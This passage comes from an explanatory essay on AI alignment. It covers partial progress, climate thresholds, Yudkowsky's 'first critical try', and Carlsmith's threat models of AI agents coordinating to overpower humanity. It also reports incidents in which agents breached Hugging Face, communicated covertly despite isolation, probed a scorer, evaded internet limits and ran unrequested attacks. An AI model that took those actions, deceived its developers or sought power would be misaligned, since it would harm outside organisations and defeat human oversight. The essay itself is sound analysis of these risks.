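Going from 30 to 40 units raises this probability from 30 to 40 per cent, and going from 80 to 90 raises it from 80 to 90 per cent. Every unit adds one percentage point, however many came before it. Partial progress then counts much as partial emission cuts do, except that it makes the harm less likely, while emission cuts make the harm smaller.

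This is the best reply to Colbourn, but it depends heavily on the uniform distribution. Someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard might prefer

P(*D* ≤ *e*) = (*e*/100)^5

which gives an even chance that *D* is above 87. Going from 20 to 30 units now raises the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.24 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 raises it from 33 to 59 per cent. The curve is the five-problem example again, with equal progress on every problem. In a more extreme case, where *D* certainly lies above 90, the first 90 units add nothing on their own.

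A person who calls alignment all or nothing may be making a claim about how difficult it is. Colbourn, who demands "100% watertight alignment", puts nearly all the probability on alignment being very hard. His falling threshold makes things worse, because *D*, the work required, may grow as systems become more capable. If it grows by ten units a year and researchers complete five, their chances decline even though they make progress every year.

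Even at the hard end, partial progress has expected value. The first breakthrough in the table raises the chance of success by 0.11 of a percentage point, which, with eight billion lives at stake, saves about nine million lives in expectation. That is an excellent reason to fund the research, but it does not justify launching the system, because a developer whose chance of success has risen from 0.03 to 0.14 per cent will still almost certainly fail.

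### Progress that raises the risk

Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions almost never makes the planet warmer, but AI safety research could conceivably increase the danger from AI. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that under certain assumptions safety measures are "actively dangerous". It also quotes a warning that safety and general capabilities are often hard to separate, so safety work can also produce more powerful systems.

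Progress might also make developers more willing to take risks. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched, and its developer is worried enough that the chance of a launch is only 40 per cent. The overall risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If research then lowers the chance of catastrophe after a launch to 30 per cent, and the reassured developer is certain to launch, the overall risk rises to 30 per cent even though the system is safer.

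Something similar could happen between rivals. *Why AGI is not like climate change* ranks the outcomes for two competitors from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the post acknowledges that the racer must solve alignment to get the 4. If racers expect to lose control of what they build, the 4 falls closer to 1, and holding back becomes the better response to a rival who also holds back. By the same reasoning, research that convinces companies they can probably keep control makes racing attractive again.

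These examples show that safety research can backfire, but they don't show that it usually does. The directors have to respond very strongly for the research to increase the overall risk. If they launched the improved system with a probability below two-thirds, the risk would be lower than before the research. A binding rule about when they may launch would also prevent their optimism from cancelling the gain.

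### Climate change has thresholds too

The contrast also looks less sharp from the climate side. The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. According to its 2021 assessment, scientists cannot rule out strongly increased melting of the Antarctic ice sheet or forest dieback, and such high-impact outcomes become more likely with warming. The IPCC has only medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

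A temperature target is also a threshold that the world either meets or misses. Nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide would breach the 1.5°C target, but the IPCC has estimated the odds for emissions from the start of 2020 onwards. If people emitted another 900 billion tonnes, the chance of staying below 1.5°C would be 17 per cent. At 500 billion tonnes it would be 50 per cent, at 400 billion 67 per cent, and at 300 billion 83 per cent. Each of the last two cuts of 100 billion tonnes raises the probability of success by about 17 percentage points. The argument from unknown difficulty applies here, with probabilities based on measurements and models of the climate. Alignment researchers have no comparable estimates, so they cannot say whether further progress would raise their probability of success by a lot or a little.

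The economist Martin Weitzman went further in 2009, arguing that the case for cutting emissions may rest mainly on a small chance of extreme outcomes. That depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses grow. If a loss ten times as large is 20 times less likely, each tenfold step adds half as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total stays finite. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total keeps growing until the loss covers everything people value. Economists call this second case a fat tail. On Weitzman's view, climate policy is largely insurance against catastrophe, and a partial cut in emissions is valuable because it makes catastrophe less likely.

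Partial progress on AI safety still differs from partial emission cuts in what happens after a threshold is crossed. If part of the Antarctic ice sheet begins an irreversible retreat, each further tonne of carbon dioxide still affects heatwaves, harvests and the tipping points not yet crossed. But if people permanently lose control of AI, further alignment research can no longer help them, however much they learned from earlier, smaller failures.

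### Paying for safety when the threshold is unknown

One might expect people to contribute if every contribution makes a catastrophe less likely. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding.

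When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. In a third version the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and every group suffered the loss. The groups bought only 77 chips on average, which was below the lowest possible threshold. Only one group bought more than 100, which reduced its chance of the loss to 93 per cent. Yet these students had proposed higher targets than those who knew the threshold, 166 chips on average compared with 152.

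The incentives explain why. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the uniform example above. The student who contributes it pays €1 and has an expected gain of €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 that the chip pays him directly. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so partial progress was well worth its price, but nine-tenths of the benefit went to other people. If the threshold were known to be 150 chips, the student who contributed the 150th would save himself €15.

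Fat tails don't seem to change this. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that uncertainty about the threshold typically makes cooperation between countries collapse, and that it makes little difference whether the distribution has thin or fat tails. Weitzman's argument may therefore give each country only a weak reason to act, even if it gives humanity as a whole a strong one.

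Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how precisely students would have to know the threshold to have reason to keep buying expensive chips. A student who drops one saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have paid him. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, dropping it also raises his expected loss by €15/*w*, so he has reason to keep buying only if *w* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The experimental results fit this prediction. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. When it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, no group avoided the catastrophe.

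People may also learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Three-quarters of the groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Among those that learned nothing more, 30 per cent contributed at least $120, the middle of the range. The share was 40 per cent among groups warned halfway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 70 per cent among those warned at that point that it lay between $108 and $132. Each version had only ten groups, and the difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant, although groups with the more precise warning contributed significantly more in the later rounds.

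AI developers resemble the students who faced the widest range, because nobody knows how much safety work is enough. A company that pays for this work protects its competitors' families as well as its own. The developers' problem is worse in one respect, because they can gain something by being first and the students could not. The students played for small sums, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to what companies would do if they believed their own survival was at stake.

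For the climate, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend measures that don't rely on fear of the threshold. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. A licence that a developer could keep only by doing the required safety work would have a similar effect, because the developer itself would lose by doing less. Regulators would also have to detect violations. *Why AGI is not like climate change* suggests monitoring companies' computing power, one of the few inputs to AI development that outsiders can observe.

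## Is there only one chance to get it right?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system whose misalignment could cause a catastrophe that people could not undo. If that try fails, he argues, no regulator will be in a position to withdraw the developer's licence and no other company will be able to learn from the mistake, as they could after a lesser failure.

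Yudkowsky would accept far less than a strong guarantee: a powerful and useful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Russell wants the yearly risk of extinction to be below one in 100 million. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and says that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that they can do it with present methods, in the time they have and without retries. If he is right, a strong guarantee is much harder still to achieve.

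### From systems that cannot win to one that can

The argument assumes that developers will eventually build an AI that could kill or permanently overpower people if it tried. They can't align this system by trial and error, because training corrects a model after it has done something wrong, and here the first serious mistake could kill everyone who might correct it. Developers must therefore rely on what they learned from weaker systems. Yudkowsky argues that alignment that works under safe conditions may fail under dangerous ones, because a more intelligent system has options and ways of thinking that the weaker ones lacked.

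Some problems may not show up early. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deliberately looks aligned to deceive its programmers. He guesses, for lack of better information, that this problem emerges about midway through the sequence of alignment problems that superintelligence poses. If so, about half of them will emerge only after systems have begun to deceive the people studying them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but this helps only to the extent that they foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

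In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the gap as one between "Before", when no AI or group of AIs could kill everyone, and "After", when one could if it preferred to. They compare the problem to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. During the trial, the townspeople can still beat Bob up and take the job away, so he has a reason to behave well that will disappear once he commands the army.

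Engineers often face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and the conditions in which it is used. A bridge carries a lorry the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI that can judge its chances of winning has a reason to act differently once those chances are good, even if nothing else about it has changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of AI cognition might let researchers predict what a system would do if it could win, or convince it in a simulation that it could. But nobody could have tested that theory on a system that really could win. The theory would also have to cover minds very different from those the researchers had studied, especially if AI systems design their own successors.

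### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses three historical cases to answer people who think that repairs, tests or practice remove the problem. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had known that nobody could repair it in person, so they had built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aircraft, which keep it in the air without making it weightless. Similarly, people's ability to retrain an AI or shut it down protects them only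 as long as it works.

The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics very well. But no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

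France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest, which they thought would take an army at least three days, and probably a week, to cross. In 1940 the Germans crossed it faster, and France fell before it could apply the lesson. France could recover from losing many skirmishes, but it could lose the war only once. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a shoe company, which can redesign a bad shoe several times but usually can't start again after its money runs out.

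These cases show that a project can have experience, tests and a means of repair and still fail permanently. Yudkowsky chose cases that failed, so they don't show how often this happens. He acknowledges that most space probes succeed. Viking 1 landed safely on its first attempt, and the German army also succeeded in 1940 with only one chance.

Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to think that AI will resemble the failures. He argues that developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space, and compares the developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but little idea why. Researchers cannot trace how a model gets from input to output, which supports his view. The Maginot Line is also the closest of his cases to a misaligned AI, because the German army was looking for the gap, whereas a valve can leak without anything searching for what the engineers failed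 to test.

### Four ways to be overpowered

Having only one chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that, by definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, so every existential risk gives people only one chance. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water also gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, because they have learned enough from similar, less dangerous attempts.

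Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI system, or a group of them, could overpower humanity if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AI being unable to overpower them and must rely on it choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower people | Carlsmith's view of whether people can avoid it |
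|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over without help from others | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents that are able to coordinate try together | Harder, though people may prevent or delay it |
| Short-term correlated | Several agents seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still |
| Long-term correlated | Several agents seek power over a longer time, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to respond |

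To prevent a unilateral advantage, people would have to spread power widely and keep improving their defences. But only other powerful AI agents may be able to stop a powerful AI agent. For example, a bank that faces a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent guard. If the guard and the hacker could work together, these defences would have created a coordinated advantage in place of a unilateral one.

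Carlsmith sees some ways to avoid this. AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own could do part of the guarding, as could conventional technology whose properties people can verify. Developers could also deny the agents private channels of communication. He expects these measures to become difficult with highly superintelligent agents. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group will probably gain a coordinated advantage eventually.

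Blocking communication between agents doesn't prevent correlated attempts to rebel. Suppose there are ten agents, people can handle at most four rebelling at once, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of rebelling in a given week. If their decisions are independent, the chance that five or more rebel in the same week is about one in 40 million. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each week of a war that gives every agent a 50 per cent chance of rebelling. The chance that five or more rebel in the same week rises to about 0.6 per cent, even though the agents haven't communicated. Carlsmith adds that one agent's visible attempt could prompt the others to rebel.

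He also warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. A company may launch a model on an announced date, but a group of agents could gain an advantage gradually, as businesses and armies hand over more of their work. Each more powerful system after that may be another critical try.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about using superintelligences to restrain one another. He expects them to negotiate an arrangement that benefits them all and leaves people out. He also says that if such a plan fails as a whole, people won't get a second chance.

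### Failures that people survive

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often conflates this claim with a different one, that experiments and failures before the critical try teach nothing about alignment. Christiano expects them to teach a lot, because researchers can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and have standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they know they don't yet meet.

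He also denies that developers must move from weak systems to strong ones in a single step. They can keep training for alignment as intelligence gradually increases, and AI systems may greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He responds to the concern that deception hides half of the other problems by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. People die if researchers fail to solve it, but solving it would let them study the problems it would have hidden.

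Christiano is not confident that the outcome will be good. He thinks an AI takeover could resemble an abrupt coup, and that companies can build profitable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists.

Some later researchers are more hopeful. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that people "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models require a lot of capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and progress in the field has been very smooth.

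Both men qualify their optimism. Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, writes that he is only "fairly convinced" of his thesis.

Garriga-Alonso's reasons also work much better against a unilateral advantage than against the other three kinds. Smooth progress makes it less likely that one model will leap ahead of the world, but businesses can still smoothly hand power to many models. Yudkowsky makes the related point that step-by-step change can still be too fast to respond to. The German battalions entered France one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between the first and the last.

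A misaligned model might not need a decisive strategic advantage to make the outcome irreversible. Hubinger agrees that a single new model is unlikely to gain one, but expects developers to use their models to design the next generation. A misaligned model could then align its successor with itself instead of with people, and leave the takeover to a more capable descendant. In that case, the critical mistake would come well before any AI could take over.

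### How much carries over

Yudkowsky and his defenders reply to Christiano that they never claimed people would learn nothing. The 2022 list says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Their concern is whether that information will be enough. NASA's experience with earlier probes probably kept the Mars Observer from failing sooner, but the spacecraft still failed.

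The remaining disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to systems that could win against humanity. Yudkowsky has illustrated his side with invented numbers. In his example, 24 things change between the weaker systems and the stronger ones. Researchers observe early versions of 12 and deliberately reproduce six more, so the other six take them by surprise. He says everyone dies if a third of their solutions then fail.

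His conclusion follows if people need every solution to work. Suppose they do, and each of the six surprises independently leaves the solutions intact with probability *q*. The chance that they survive all six is

*q*^6

This is about 9 per cent if *q* is two-thirds, 74 per cent if *q* is 95 per cent, and 94 per cent if *q* is 99 per cent. The risk of failure is as low as one in 100 million only if each surprise has at most about a one-in-600-million chance of breaking something essential. A researcher can therefore believe that lessons usually carry over, and expect people to survive, but still be far from having a strong guarantee. The odds are much better if any one solution is enough, as with the five alternative methods in the climate comparison.

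Critics also doubt that so many things will change at once. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may meet most of the changes one at a time, while mistakes are still survivable. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that sudden thresholds in machine intelligence are only the authors' best guess and that their arguments don't depend on them. They expect many critical differences between weak systems and the first ones powerful enough to be dangerous, even if developers have plenty of time to study the weak ones.

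Developers can't test at least one change in an AI's circumstances in advance, because they would have to give it a real opportunity to overpower humanity. That alone doesn't establish how dangerous the change is. As one critic of Yudkowsky observed, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Gaining the ability to overpower people may hardly affect the behaviour of an AI that isn't aiming to do so, but if the AI behaved well only because it lacked the opportunity, its good record is very little evidence of what it will do next. The most valuable lesson from weaker systems would therefore be a reliable way to tell these two cases apart, which is harder when a model can detect that it is being tested.

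### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had a serious failure that people survived. While it was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

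OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, together with reports by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

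OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules.

Even so, agents continued to take unauthorised actions. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

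Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April.

The Hugging Face incident gives Christiano and Garriga-Alonso some support. People stopped the agents, outsiders investigated, and the company changed its plans. They also learned that agents far from superintelligent had found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. This bears on Carlsmith's proposal to keep agents from coordinating, and a developer that relies on isolation now has good reason to check that it works.

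But OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the probable culprits until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim had publicly disclosed it. That was soon enough in July, but it might not be against agents that could copy themselves widely or disable the people looking for them. A week's delay would also matter if several agents sought power within days of one another, as in Carlsmith's short-term correlated case. If their attempts came six months apart, people would still have most of that time to regain control.

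The September incident suggests that the lessons of July did not fully carry over, even within one company and over only ten weeks. This is weak evidence about any particular repair, because the two failures were different and OpenAI may have fixed the first. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes similar evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute. With some safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

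None of these agents had a realistic chance of overpowering humanity, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one. If METR is right about their motives, OpenAI could remove their interest in the scorer and still not know whether a more capable system was hiding other aims. The attack doesn't show that such a system would try to take over, but it is strong evidence against the claim that current training reliably keeps agents within their instructions.

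More survivable failures would not settle the question either. An airline can estimate how many dangerous incidents end in a crash because its records include both crashes and near misses. Records of AI failures can only include those that left somebody able to investigate. A hundred such failures might teach developers a great deal about how agents go wrong, but surviving them all would not establish people's chance of surviving the next one, against a stronger system.

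Yudkowsky does not expect mathematical proof to help a developer that needs more confidence than this. He writes that proving an AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle".

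## What can be proved about an AI model, and what can no proof do?

Yudkowsky's remark concerns an AI's effects on the world. Mathematicians can prove a great deal about a program itself, because its text is as precise as an equation. Formal verification, such as the proof about the invoice guard, is a machine-checked proof that a system meets a precisely written requirement for every input.

### A kernel and a compiler

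The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory, so a fault in it can expose everything on the machine. In 2009 seL4's developers proved that its C code always behaves as its specification describes. They later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, and showed that the specification implies strong security properties. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, although the developers have not proved every property for every platform.

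Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, or one for every 300 verified lines. Part of that effort went into new research and tools, so a second kernel should take less work.

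The proof also rests on assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code must be correct, and the hardware must work as advertised. Another 1,200 lines of start-up code must load the kernel correctly, and no other device may bypass the processor and overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing, so an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes. The developers write that even with a mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

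CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into machine code. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France proved that the machine code behaves as the original program prescribes. Their 42,000 lines of definitions and proof took about three person-years. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested a range of compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. They found some in the unverified parts of CompCert, but no wrong translations in the verified part after about six years of processor time.

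Both teams wrote their software with a proof in mind and knew what each line was for, whereas a neural network's weights come out of training. An engineer could verify the fairly short program that runs a model, but this would show only that the computer does the arithmetic on the weights correctly. A proof about the model's behaviour has to deal with the weights themselves.

### Bounds on a network with two neurons

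Such a proof must follow a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing. The lower bound on y is the smallest h1 minus the largest h2, or 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This proves, with only a few additions and subtractions, that y lies in [0.6, 1.4] for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

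The true range is half as wide. As long as both neurons are positive, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method misses this because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated. For y to equal 0.6, x1 would have to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second. The network would meet a requirement that y stay below 1.3, but this method couldn't prove it.

The slack grows with depth because each layer starts from the overly wide ranges computed for the previous one. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer block computes the sum and difference of two numbers, and the second computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The block returns the original numbers, so their true ranges never change. But the interval method doubles the width of both ranges in every block, provided the designer adds constants that keep all the bounds above zero. After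 ten blocks, the method gives a correct but useless bound about 205 wide for a range that is really 0.2 wide.

Better tools track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives the exact answer for the small network. This is harder when a neuron might be either positive or cut off at zero. A tool can then examine the two cases separately, but 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases.

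Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. The user adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top class has probability at least *p*A and every other class at most *p*B, then no change to the image smaller than

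*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *R* is the certified radius, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images regarded as lists of numbers. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. Spread evenly over an image of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, that permits a change of 0.003 in each, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

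The user has to estimate *p*A by sampling, so the certificate holds only at a confidence level the user chooses. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the user can certify a radius of about 1.9 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Doubling that radius would take about 500 trillion copies. The certificate also applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network. It shows only that small changes leave the answer the same, so a classifier that mistakes a lorry for open sky can still get a certificate for that answer.

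### Proofs that use an explanation

Interval bounds don't take into account what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a model does its task. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), each with a single layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models give much more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets most of it.

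The simplest proof is to run a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues also tried strategies that use the explanation to examine far fewer cases. The table gives four of their 102 strategies.

| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
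| Use more of the explanation of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the paths | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second strategy cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. After that the proofs become much weaker. Gross and colleagues attribute this to parts of the network that their explanation doesn't cover and that look like noise. The proof must allow for the errors from these parts combining in the worst possible way, even if they nearly cancel in practice, so the slack builds up much as it does with interval bounds.

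With this method, even a wrong explanation produces a valid, though weak, bound, because the calculation uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. This would also help researchers who never expect to prove a large model safe.

However, the proved figure is an average. An accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a company worried about one hidden trigger needs to know about all of them. The company also could not run a language model on every input, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs.

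### The largest networks in the competition

Teams that build verification tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. In each problem, a tool has limited time to prove a property or find an input that violates it.

The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool verified it, because a tool that runs out of time scores no points. Several smaller networks are easier to verify than their size suggests. For instance, one group contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

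| Networks in the competition | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is more than 7,000 times as many as the large image classifier and about 13 million times as many as the vision transformers, which resemble Kimi K2 more closely. The people who proposed those transformers deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that verification tools would have a chance of handling them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the transformers have two or three layers and classify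 only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

The properties are narrow too. For the large image classifier, the tools check whether small changes to the pixel values, from just one to all 150,528, can change the label. One set of problems concerns language, including whether a system recognises that a user is asking if it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network. If the language model turns an unusual question into numbers outside the range they checked, the proof doesn't cover that question.

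Verification tools also make mistakes. The organisers give ten points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In 2025 they counted 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from one tool, five from another and two from a third. When they allowed for tiny rounding differences between computers, the first tool's count rose to 437. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input that barely violates a rule on one machine may satisfy it on another.

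### When an AI writes the proof

AI systems have begun to do some of the work that made seL4 so expensive. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small checking program examines every step. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, and the AI can try again.

In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested how often language models could write a program and a proof that it met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. On a related Dafny test, in which the models only had to complete the proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. That same month the company Math Inc. announced that its AI had completed a machine-checked proof of the strong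 prime number theorem in three weeks, with some guidance from experts. Mathematicians had finished only part of the same project in 18 months.

These results suggest that 300 verified lines a year is no longer a good guide to how much work verified software takes. But most of the programs in the benchmark are short, so success on them doesn't show how much work a new kernel would take. People must also still decide what the software should do, just as they must write the invoice guard's list.

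AI has also made verification tools faster to write. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report that its makers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The same makers' older tool, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer problems. But tools in this competition don't have to supply a checkable proof when they report a property as proved. Kaulen and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. That goal seems more urgent now that an AI can write a competitive tool faster than people can review it.

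AI-written proofs help less with a trained network's weights than with ordinary programs. When a program is hard to verify, its author can rewrite it, add comments about what each part must preserve, and try again. Developers can't rewrite a trained network line by line, and they often have no exact requirement for the AI to prove. A short proof may also not exist. One bad input is enough to show that a network breaks a rule, but most computer scientists believe that for some networks every proof that no bad input exists is enormously long, so even a better human or AI mathematician couldn't find a short one.

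### No program can check every program

Some limits will remain however good the tools become. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, which includes "never does harm" if someone can define it.

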